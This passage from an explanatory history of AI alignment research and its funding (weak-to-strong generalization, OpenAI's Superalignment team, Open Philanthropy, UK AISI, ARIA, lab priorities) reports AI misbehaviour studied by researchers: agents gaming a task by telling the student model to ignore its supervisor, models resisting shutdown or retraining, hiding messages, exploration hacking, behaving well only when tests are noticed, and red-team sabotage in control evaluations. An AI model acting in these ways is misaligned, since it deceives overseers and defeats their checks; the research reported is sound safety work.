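The 2023 paper's quick experiment gave theorists a precise question, and some of the researchers who took up the problem worked on the theory the paper had lacked. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) contains proofs of upper and lower limits on the student's errors. The main obstacles turned out to be the quality of the supervisor and what the training rewards, and too much training makes the student copy its supervisor's mistakes. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student decides when it needs the supervisor's labels, which helped in all the experiments. But this depends on the student judging honestly, and other experiments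 had already found that strong models can deceive weak ones.

The best result so far came from AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The team included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper. The task was again to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers recovered 23% of the gap after seven days of adjusting earlier methods. The agents recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

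The gap between the weak and strong models was much smaller than in 2023, since the strong model was only eight times the size of the weak one, which kept each training run under two hours. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. But when the team tried another of the agents' successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

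According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team chose this problem because it has one objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The agents still tried to cheat. In one mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the strong model to pick it and ignore the supervisor. The humans caught this because they could still understand what the agents were doing. This part of the 2023 plan already works for problems with a clear score, but it doesn't yet help with questions that nobody knows how to score, including much of the theory that Leike wanted to postpone.

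### The $10 million Fast Grants

OpenAI released the paper together with a grant programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt's side. The programme also took over more than $2 million that OpenAI had planned to give away as prizes, according to a note on Collin Burns's talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

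Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

The call named three main topics and several smaller ones, without setting aside a sum for each:

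- Weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI was especially keen to support.
- Interpretability, including the possibility of building a lie detector for AI.
- Scalable oversight.
- Other work, such as honesty, whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, resistance to attacks, and tests for measuring all of these.

The open-ended list of grant topics did not include theory. A proof about scalable oversight or generalisation would still have fitted two of the main topics, and Leike had named both as good subjects for theorists. But a one-year fellowship suits someone who can get results within a year, and newcomers from machine learning were more likely to propose experiments. The topics resemble those of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call.

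The four-week promise made the funder's decisions faster. It was unrelated to how quickly research produces evidence, so it would have helped a theorist as much as an experimenter.

### The end of the team

The team lasted ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever and other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

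When he left OpenAI, Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike, by contrast, wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

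A few days later Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it had promised. The report fits with what Leike wrote under his own name.

The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", which Leike took to mean everything the company could use in July 2023 plus everything it had on order. OpenAI would provide this over four years, without a yearly schedule. The computing power was promised for the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute, so the new team was never clearly entitled to all of it. The amount was also fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the pledged amount would have been only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year. Even so, after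 ten months the team was having trouble getting enough computing power for its experiments, which fell far short of the plan Leike had described.

### Priorities inside the company

The history of OpenAI's earlier alignment work suggests why the company disbanded the Superalignment team. Until 2022, one group in the alignment team worked on current models and another worked on problems future models would bring. After ChatGPT's success, Leike told Filan, the first kind of work spread to other teams and came to involve more than 100 people. The second kind became the Superalignment team, with about 20. Slow feedback cannot explain OpenAI's decision, because the team was doing the kind of research that gives quick feedback.

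Both groups ran experiments on language models and could measure their progress. But the first group's results made ChatGPT a better product, while the second group's would be useful only if much more capable models arrived. Leike had pointed out that AI companies had become more willing to invest in alignment because human feedback made their models more valuable. He had also expressed concern that a company might earn a billion dollars a week from a model its safety experts weren't sure about.

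This explains the shortage of computing power better than it explains the choice of research. Leike chose experiments because, as he had argued since 2022, they give faster feedback and are easier to judge. The company's leaders then decided how to prioritize those experiments against its products. The quarrel over Altman's dismissal may also have hurt the team, since Sutskever lost much of his influence as a result.

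OpenAI moved the team's remaining members into its other research groups and did not immediately create a similar team. It put Schulman, who had co-written the 2022 statement, in charge of alignment research, but he left for Anthropic that August. In September 2024 OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team, mainly to explain the company's mission to staff and the public, and disbanded it in February 2026.

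OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, describes moving forward in small steps with constant testing, instead of working backwards from imagined end states. Leike had worked backwards from an aligned superintelligence in 2027, asking what the team would need in 2026 and 2025. So OpenAI's leaders may also have come to think that research on future models gets too little feedback from reality. But they published the statement after they ended the team, so it is weak evidence about why they did so.

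Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and his team there works on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and the same goal of an automated alignment researcher.

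## 2025: Two funding calls with different emphases

In February 2025, nine months after OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. In July the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project with £15 million. Both funders wanted to prepare for AI more capable than people, doubted that existing methods would be enough, and hoped to attract researchers new to alignment. But Open Philanthropy mostly asked for experiments in which researchers try to make language models misbehave, while the institute put cryptography and complexity theory at the top of its list.

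### Open Philanthropy's favourites

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) covers 21 research areas. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff aimed to answer it within two weeks and to decide on full proposals within roughly two months. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, with the upper end five times the 2021 limit. Grants could pay for anything from the use of a company's model to a new research organisation. Staff treated the call partly as a test of demand and said they could spend substantially more if the proposals were good enough. Applications closed on 15 April, but according to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), applicants whom staff had asked to revise their first attempt had until 15 July.

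The staff starred eight areas that they were especially eager to fund. They marked three others with a dagger to show that they would set a high bar there, and advised anyone with a choice to pick something else.

| Group of areas | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
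| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Six of the eight stars are in the first two groups, where the work consists almost entirely of experiments on language models. One starred area is control evaluations, which test whether people could use an AI safely even if it were trying to sabotage them. Researchers pick a useful job that also gives the AI a chance to do harm, such as writing software. A "blue team" designs a system for getting the job done safely, perhaps with a weaker, trusted model that reads the code and passes suspicious parts to a person. A "red team" then takes control of the AI that writes the code and tries to slip a harmful flaw past the blue team. If the red team succeeds, the blue team changes its system and they repeat the test. Each round has a clear result, and the researchers don't need to know whether the AI would really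 turn against its developers, because the red team makes it do so.

The other starred areas in these groups also let researchers run experiments. They could plant a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, then test whether safety training removes it. They could study when models pretend to accept their training to keep other goals, or when they hide messages in their written reasoning. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a detailed guide to the areas, reports substantial progress on hidden triggers. Some groups had built models whose planted behaviour survived safety training, and others had responded with ways to detect or remove it.

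The staff also tried to choose experiments whose results would carry over to far more capable AI. In the worked example, the chance of this was only 30%. For jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules, they wanted cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. They excluded plain mistakes because they expected those to disappear as models improved.

In the guide, Open Philanthropy discussed debate mainly as a method to test by attacking it. It suggested running debates and other oversight methods under the rules of a control evaluation, with some of the AI systems trying to sabotage the outcome.

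### Where theory fitted in

One starred area, estimating the probability of rare failures, did suit theorists. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every billion answers. A company that checks a million answers has about a 0.1% chance of seeing this, but it would soon happen after release if the model gave billions of answers a day. Researchers at ARC, the organisation Christiano founded, had asked whether one could estimate such a probability from the numbers inside the network, without waiting for the event. Open Philanthropy called this a favourite topic for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. It preferred settings where the event was common enough for researchers to find the true probability by brute force and check the estimate against it, which gives theorists feedback almost as quickly as an experiment does.

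The study of inductive biases got neither a star nor a dagger. A vast number of possible networks would fit the same training data equally well but behave differently in situations the data don't cover. Inductive biases are the tendencies of the training process to produce some of these networks and not others. A good theory of them might predict whether training will produce a model that schemes against its developers. But the staff thought that "wherever possible" it made more sense to run thorough experiments on today's models than to do mathematics.

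The staff made an exception for questions that experiments alone cannot settle, such as how a model would behave on every possible input. They expected these questions to matter more as AI improved, partly because people might have reason to distrust the models' answers. Theorists still had to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic cases, and to check that their claims mostly hold for real neural networks. The staff also preferred, but did not require, regular experiments to test the theory, first on toy models and then on language models as early as possible.

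Conceptual research and entirely new approaches to superintelligence both got daggers. Conceptual research included essays by people who knew the arguments about AI risk well, on topics such as when it would be safe to hand alignment research over to AI. It also included the questions from MIRI's old programme of how to recognise an agent and which superintelligent minds would be stable when they reflected on themselves. The staff wrote that progress in understanding agency had been extremely difficult and remote from real AI systems. They accepted that this was partly because the research concerned systems that did not exist yet, but still wanted applicants to connect it with experiments wherever they could.

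Applicants proposing new approaches to superintelligence needed a strong record of progress in a difficult field with limited feedback loops. They also had to argue that the central problems were tractable, with some opportunity for real-world feedback. The staff offered planning grants of three or six months so that someone with an unproven idea could work it out before asking for more funding.

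The third dagger marked an engineering project to design language models that are easier to interpret from the start. Applicants had to plan on eventually training one at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small public model. The staff warned, as they had for conceptual research, that the area's intellectual appeal had been out of proportion to its tractability and that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". The daggers therefore marked subjects, theoretical or not, where the staff had seen little progress and doubted their ability to judge new proposals.

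Open Philanthropy said in the call that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to show which research was objectively most important. Nine years earlier, Dewey had spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Staff on the 2025 call encouraged everyone to send a 300-word summary and promised to respond within two weeks, so they couldn't spend 100 hours on each theorist who applied. This speed probably worked against research that takes a long time to understand, however long it takes to do.

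### Research that takes decades

Open Philanthropy wanted the call to help make AI agents safe when they are close to human ability, and to find techniques that would still work far beyond it. The staff were much less confident in experiments for the second goal. They thought that many methods for early systems would stop working once an AI could completely outsmart people. The remaining obstacles seemed to them to need fundamental research towards a more principled theory of how AI systems behave, rather than straightforward engineering.

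They admitted in a footnote that basic research in any field often takes many years or decades to produce anything useful, but gave three reasons for funding it anyway.

- AI might take many years to become dangerously superhuman.
- Society might decide to slow AI down out of concern for safety.
- If AI kept advancing quickly, increasingly powerful AI assistants could automate the research.

Theorists would have more time if AGI arrived later or governments slowed its development, and AI assistants could shorten each attempt. A later arrival has since become harder to rely on. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much more accurately than he had. Governments have not agreed on the slowdown that MIRI, among others, campaigns for. The case for funding theory therefore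 now depends mostly on AI assistants, as it did in Leike's plan at OpenAI.

That argument doesn't clearly favour paying theorists today. As the staff put it, work done now could make early AI assistants more reliable and help automate theory sooner. Making assistants reliable mostly requires experiments on language models, which is where most of the stars were. Preparing to automate theory could include theoretical work, but only work that an assistant could continue, such as precisely stated problems.

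### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, totaling $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. The average grant was under $800,000, close to the average in the 2021 round. Berger credited the call with helping to bring about the increase, but he gave no separate figure for the call or for any of its 21 areas, so it is unclear whether any proposal in an area marked with a dagger was funded.

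Berger's explanation was that in early 2025 better AI was making empirical safety work more tractable, and that the main shortage was now of money and people rather than useful lines of research. This argument is more about how relevant experiments had become than how quickly researchers could run them. In 2021 Cotra had to look for tasks on which GPT-3 was narrowly superhuman. By 2025 models sometimes acted strategically to avoid being shut down or retrained, so researchers had far more behaviour worth studying.

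Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts combined spending on technical safety, security and training for newcomers at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. If Berger's figures use the same definitions, technical safety research also grew faster than the rest of the programme, rising from about 27% of the total to about 45%.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, roughly a quarter of Berger's figure. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, was presumably using a narrower category. By that estimate, the British fund was larger than everything Open Philanthropy, the biggest foundation, had spent on the subject in 2024.

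### The institute's reasoning

UK AISI's alignment team had published its plan in May, two months before the fund opened. The team wrote that no known technical method is reliable once AI passes human level. It thought a trustworthy method would need a theoretical argument for why it works, experimental data to check the argument, and engineering to make it cheap. Researchers can't easily tell which of these is most lacking, so they tend to choose problems that are attractive in theory or easy to test. Open Philanthropy had warned applicants about choosing problems for their theoretical appeal, but the team was worried about both tendencies.

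The team's answer was to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The team sketches a safety case for an alignment method that doesn't fully work yet and looks for steps that nobody can support. It then tries to turn each gap into a precise question for an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, and to pay people in that field to answer it.

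The team focused first on making AI honest, because a deceptive AI can hide its other flaws. People could ask an honest AI whether a plan might cause harm, or use it for further alignment research without fear of sabotage. Honesty is also easier to define than most other goals, and people can sometimes check it. The team admitted that an honest AI doing research could still be wrong.

The first full sketch was about debate, which Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, had helped to invent. To show that debate training had produced a trustworthy AI, a developer would have to defend four claims:

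1. The training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well.
3. The systems will behave in a similar way after release.
4. For safety, it is enough that they answer correctly most of the time.

The prover-estimator theorem, which was still unpublished when the team wrote its plan, supports the second claim but leaves the first open. A model might deliberately avoid certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Existing learning theory can predict when training will come close to the best possible result, but only for convex problems, which are shaped like a single valley. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. The team hoped that singular learning theory, the branch of mathematics Timaeus uses, would describe real networks better.

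The claim about behaviour after release might hold if developers keep training the model while people use it. The last claim is harder to support because the team wants to prove asymptotic guarantees, which would still allow dishonest answers in a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is 1 in 10,000 and the model answers a million questions, it could give 100 dishonest answers within the guarantee. Most would do little harm if they occurred at random, but a model that can choose when to fail could save all 100 for the questions where a lie matters most. The team said it was still far from being able to write a complete safety case of this kind.

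It preferred asymptotic guarantees because experiments on current models might be too weak as evidence about future ones, and a full mathematical proof that a particular AI is safe might be impossible in practice. But it also wanted experiments. It noted that experiments had helped reveal the obstacle to debate that Barnes described in 2020, and it wanted to know whether the same obstacle turns up in debates between real models. In one proposed test, a red team trains bad goals into a model and alignment researchers then try to remove them. This is nearly the same as the hidden-trigger experiment that Open Philanthropy had starred. The funders disagreed less about which experiments were worth running than about whether to use theory to decide what to test.

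The team thought that most of its open problems were independent, and that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only existing problems. Soares had argued in 2018 that some confusions have to be cleared up in order, so extra theorists can't speed up that work. Both could be right, since the confusions MIRI worked on were vaguer than the institute's problems, many of which are ready to hand to a complexity theorist. If the institute is right about its own list, a shortage of people slows this kind of theory more than the length of each attempt does.

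A reader of the plan did not expect debate to work but liked that many of the problems would be useful without it. The reader doubted that researchers could always define a fuzzy idea first and apply it later. "Systematic human error", for example, might cover every error people make if the model of them were detailed enough. A member of the team replied that the team would assume only that people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions. The protocol would then check whether errors on such a fraction could change the answer, and report uncertainty if so. The assumption was still a big one, but weaker than assuming that people's errors are unbiased.

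### A list that starts with mathematics

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the Alignment Project's topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, then computational complexity, then economics and game theory. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, staff deliberately concentrated on areas they thought the AI safety community underrated. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* describes the result as "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

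The institute also warned that the amount of detail on each area did not indicate its importance, because it mostly reflected what the staff and their collaborators had worked on. Open Philanthropy had said much the same about its own list. Both lists therefore partly reflect the backgrounds of the people who wrote them. Open Philanthropy's evaluators knew experiments on language models, and the institute's team was led by an inventor of debate.

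UK AISI's *Learning Theory* discusses at length inductive biases, the subject Open Philanthropy had left unmarked. The institute argued that understanding and steering these biases is the most practical way to prevent a model from behaving well in training and badly afterwards. It also wrote that without a theory of training, developers are building AGI by trial and error. It asked, for instance, which training methods make a model more likely to be helpful or deceptive, and whether the same training setup can lead to several distinct outcomes that researchers could map in advance.

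The institute still wanted theory about real systems. In one question, it asked for guarantees about agents that can run on the largest existing hardware, instead of idealised reasoners that no computer could run. MIRI's 2016 theory would have had difficulty meeting that requirement, which is close to Open Philanthropy's condition that theorists test their claims on real networks. The two funders agreed on what good theory looks like, but the institute was keener to find it.

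UK AISI's project was also better placed to judge theoretical work. Its listed advisers include two theoretical computer scientists, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln. Lincoln argued that provable guarantees suit alignment because a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure, meaning a system that searches hard for ways around it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which is known for control experiments, was also an adviser. None of the four technical advisers on the panel that reviewed MIRI in 2016 was a theorist from outside machine learning.

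Because the institute chose underrated areas, it is hard to tell how highly it valued theory overall. If the largest foundation is already paying for experiments, a new, smaller fund can achieve more by paying for something else, even if its staff agree with the foundation about everything.

### Sixty awards from 800 applications

The institute announced the first awards in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. At most 7.5% of all applications succeeded, compared with about 59% of those shortlisted.

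The total had grown from £15 million to £27 million, roughly $36 million, with OpenAI contributing £5.6 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the range of grants as £50,000 to £1 million, and the average comes to about £450,000. Recipients could also get cloud computing and advice from the institute's own researchers. The institute took nearly seven months from opening the fund to announcing the awards, much longer than Open Philanthropy's target of two months, but it considered theorists' proposals more thoroughly.

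Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford received a grant for a project that runs from theory to experiment. Training a neural network is often compared to a ball rolling downhill, where height stands for the size of the network's errors. With ordinary methods, the ball loses speed and settles in a valley that nobody can predict. Silverstein and a colleague had developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball loses no energy to friction and keeps moving. Theorists can calculate how likely it is to be in each place.

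The new project will test the method at a meaningful scale and find out whether changing one part of a standard language model makes training faster. If it works, the researchers will try to control an inductive bias by steering training towards more complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. They will learn fairly quickly whether the mathematics describes real networks, but it will take much longer to learn whether the method prevents deception in a very capable model.

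Six of the 60 awards give some idea of the mix of experiments and theory, though they are not a fair sample. The institute picked three to show the range of its portfolio. The other three come from announcements by the recipients' universities, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). When an announcement gives little more than a title, the award's classification is a guess.

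| Project | Led by | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio | Design of a new kind of AI system |
| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Silverstein and Ganguli, Stanford | Theory, then experiments |
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann, Yale, and Stephen Morris, MIT | Economic theory |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Ben Van Roy, Stanford | Theory |
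| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, Stanford | Statistics, probably mostly theory |
| Designing Human-AI Interactions | Alex Smolin, Toulouse, and Piotr Dworczak, Northwestern | Probably economic theory |

At least three of the six are theoretical, perhaps five. None is mainly an experiment on the misbehaviour of existing language models, the kind of work Open Philanthropy wanted most. Two are by economists who study rules and incentives, so the institute did find people outside the usual alignment groups. Bergemann and Morris, for example, will study the effects of letting designers decide what an AI remembers and forgets, which employers can't do with human staff.

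When the UK government announced the awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it said that a second round was due to open. In March the institute was still telling applicants on its website to expect the round in the summer. By August it was saying, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and several colleagues left that year to start Resolution, and the loss of the people who designed the fund may explain the change. The institute can hardly have concluded that theory had failed, because it had no results yet from the first 60 projects.

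### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA, the other British agency paying for theory, changed its plans because AI was advancing too fast. It had given its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs (ARIA (2025)). For example, engineers who wanted AI to run part of a power grid would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise requirement stating what must never happen. An AI would then propose a way to run the grid and a proof that, according to the model, it meets the requirement. A simple program would check the proof. People would have to trust only the model, the requirement and the checker, not the AI.

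The programme set aside £18 million, about 30% of its budget, for a nonprofit that would develop the machine learning needed for this. ARIA planned to fund up to five teams for three and a half months each while they wrote full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the final applications were due, it cancelled the competition.

David Dalrymple, the programme director at the time, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year each leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, so he thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities the programme needed, without its help. He already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

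ARIA decided to focus on the mathematical tools instead, and to make them useful for checking software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents as well as machines like power grids. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a proof that it works, which could protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He gave two reasons for moving towards software. He wanted a toolkit that would help people oversee AI systems doing long research tasks, and that those systems could extend. He also thought AI might change society sooner than he had expected, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and "feedback loops in information technology are much faster".

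Speed of feedback therefore shifted a theoretical programme to a different use but did not end it. Proofs also give AI models quick feedback, because a proof checker shows at once whether a model's code is correct in every case, whereas a model can cheat an ordinary test by handling only the cases in it. ARIA planned to release its tools for free and hoped companies would train their models with them, which would make the models better at using the tools.

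ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* still describes applications such as balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials as the eventual benefits. It cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a British government programme, also lists smaller grants for slower work, including one to Timaeus for singular learning theory and one to Vanessa Kosoy, one of the two researchers behind infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy's agenda is among the most abstract in the field.

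## What the labs fund, and how the whole field divides

Outsiders can track what foundations and governments fund through their calls for proposals and awards. AI companies employ many of the people who work on alignment but rarely disclose how much they spend on each kind of research, so the evidence about their choices comes from strategy statements and published papers.

### What the companies say

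Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that scientists rarely make rapid progress without close contact with what they study, and that in AI safety this contact comes mostly from training and testing models. Anthropic saw a role for theory but expected research grounded in experiments to matter most, because nobody can sort through all the possible systems and failures by reasoning alone. As an example, it noted that researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds that training a neural network might get stuck at settings better than anything nearby but far from the best. That fear was misplaced, while theory gave little warning of "adversarial examples", pictures changed slightly in ways that make a network misread them. The argument is more about relevance than speed, since a theorist without data may spend years on a problem that never arises.

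Anthropic also argued that a safety-minded company had to build large models itself. It said that large models behave differently from small ones, that these differences sometimes appear suddenly, and that methods such as debate work only on large models. It also said that interpretability and retraining require more than rented access to another company's model. Anthropic admitted that building such models could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

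Anthropic sorted its research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task. "Alignment capabilities" research looks for training methods that make models more honest and helpful, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work.

Anthropic said it did not know how hard alignment would be, so it planned for several cases. If alignment is easy, existing methods such as learning from human feedback are nearly enough. If it is harder, better training methods might be enough, or interpretability might be the most promising approach. If it is practically impossible, the company would collect evidence of the danger and try to persuade the world to stop. Even in this last case Anthropic wanted experiments, because it thought only large models could provide convincing evidence, and none of its plans fell back on theory.

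Anthropic called interpretability a "big, risky bet". A model that passes every test might be safe, or it might be good enough at deception to pass anyway. Anthropic thought other approaches could hardly tell these cases apart, and that looking inside the model might, though with great difficulty. Anthropic's later training research, including the 2026 experiments on blackmail and on automated researchers, has stayed within the plan.

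Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy likewise favours methods that fit into existing training, though the company has also funded research on debate and has a game theory team. Since dissolving its Superalignment team, OpenAI has described its approach as small, tested steps, but it still funds ambitious interpretability research that one of its researchers admits might not be possible.

### Counting the papers

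In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy reviewed research published by Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 relevant papers and put each in one category.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
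| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave | 1 | 1% |
| Safety of several AIs interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Safety by design covers agent foundations, AI with mathematical guarantees and AI modelled on the human brain. Its 3% only approximates the share of theory, because a proof about debate would have been counted under human feedback.

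The count is rough. A coding error made the first version miss relevant papers, and the corrected version still includes a paper only if a company's website linked to it, or if its first author worked at the company and its title contained certain words. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, commented under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, that the data missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers. Even if DeepMind wrote all the others and their true number was double, interpretability's share would rise only to about 30%, which would not change the order of the table.

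Delaney and colleagues also predicted that companies would go on neglecting safety by design, interacting AIs and models trained to misbehave. The last prediction has not held up well. By late 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team was citing better ways to train such models as a reason for changing its research. Control research had no papers in the 2024 count but has 22 in Arb Research's 2025 review of the field, which lists all three companies among those working on control.

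Strauss, Moore, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) made a newer and much larger count in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, gathering 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They were mainly interested in what happens after companies release a model, and they note in another version of the paper that Delaney and colleagues covered only work done before release. Strauss and colleagues' "alignment" category means adjusting a model after its main training, for example with human feedback. A theorem about ideal agents would not fit that definition, so the larger count can't update the 3%.

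### Why the companies publish this mix

Usefulness in products explains the top of the table well. Human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot much better at working out what a user wants. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do less work on debate and prefer the parts of this research they could already use, where the rewards would be "quicker and more likely". Researchers can test a debate protocol and get feedback in weeks, but a company might wait years for a product that needs it.

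Product needs explain the companies' interpretability research less well, since customers hardly notice it and any improvement to models is indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggested that it helps companies recruit researchers, or that it reflects Anthropic's values and history. Interpretability research is also relatively safe to publish, whereas a paper on resisting attacks may help attackers. The table therefore probably overstates the amount of interpretability work inside the companies and understates the amount of robustness work.

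Access to models and computing power could also matter, since companies might do the research that only they can do and leave the rest to others. That would explain why they run experiments on unreleased models, but not why they did much of the interpretability research of 2022 to 2024, which, as Delaney and colleagues noted, did not need the largest models and suited universities. It partly explains why companies would leave theory to others, because they have no special advantage in proving theorems and ARIA was already paying for AI with mathematical guarantees. But a company that considered theory essential could hire a whole group of theorists for less than the cost of the computing power for one large model, which Delaney and colleagues put at tens of millions of dollars.

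Speed of feedback only partly explains the numbers in the table. Training a small model to misbehave and then testing whether safety methods remove the misbehaviour gives quick results, but the companies published one such paper in two and a half years. Delaney and colleagues thought companies might worry about damaging their reputations, inviting new regulation, and being liable for dangers they had demonstrated themselves. The companies published 19 papers on interpretability, though its main benefit was expected much later.

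### DeepMind's interpretability team changes course

Feedback clearly did matter a lot to one team, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers. They had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means turning a huge collection of numbers into a procedure that a person can follow. In December 2025 they announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this was no longer their main goal. They would instead choose problems that are important for the safe arrival of AGI and measure their progress on practical tasks with today's models.

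The team's main evidence was its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 working on. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature matches one idea a person would recognise. The team had measured how accurately the features could rebuild the original activity, and some of its designs improved on this measure. But it could not say what a smaller error meant, because a perfect score was very unlikely and nobody knew how good an imperfect one had to be. The team said it learned little in the first six months about whether the method could do what the team wanted.

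The team learned more by testing sparse features on practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from these features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly wrong. The features were also poor at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. They were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model knows which people and places it has facts about. The team decided this did not justify the effort the field was putting into sparse features, and cut back its own research on them.

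The researchers could always train a new autoencoder and score it, but the score had no known connection to anything they wanted. Kutasov and colleagues ran into the same problem in their blackmail experiments at Anthropic.

The DeepMind team's favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests, and behaved well on purpose when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's group found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied noticing a test. When they subtracted this pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The group had obtained the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders had not produced a better one. Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, used the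 case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that a simple method can beat complicated ones.

It is also close to the situation Anthropic worried about in 2023, in which a model passes every test and nobody can tell why. The 8% figure needs some caution because the subtracted pattern might contain ideas about misbehaviour as well as tests, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubted this but thought researchers should check for it.

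### Two weeks at a time

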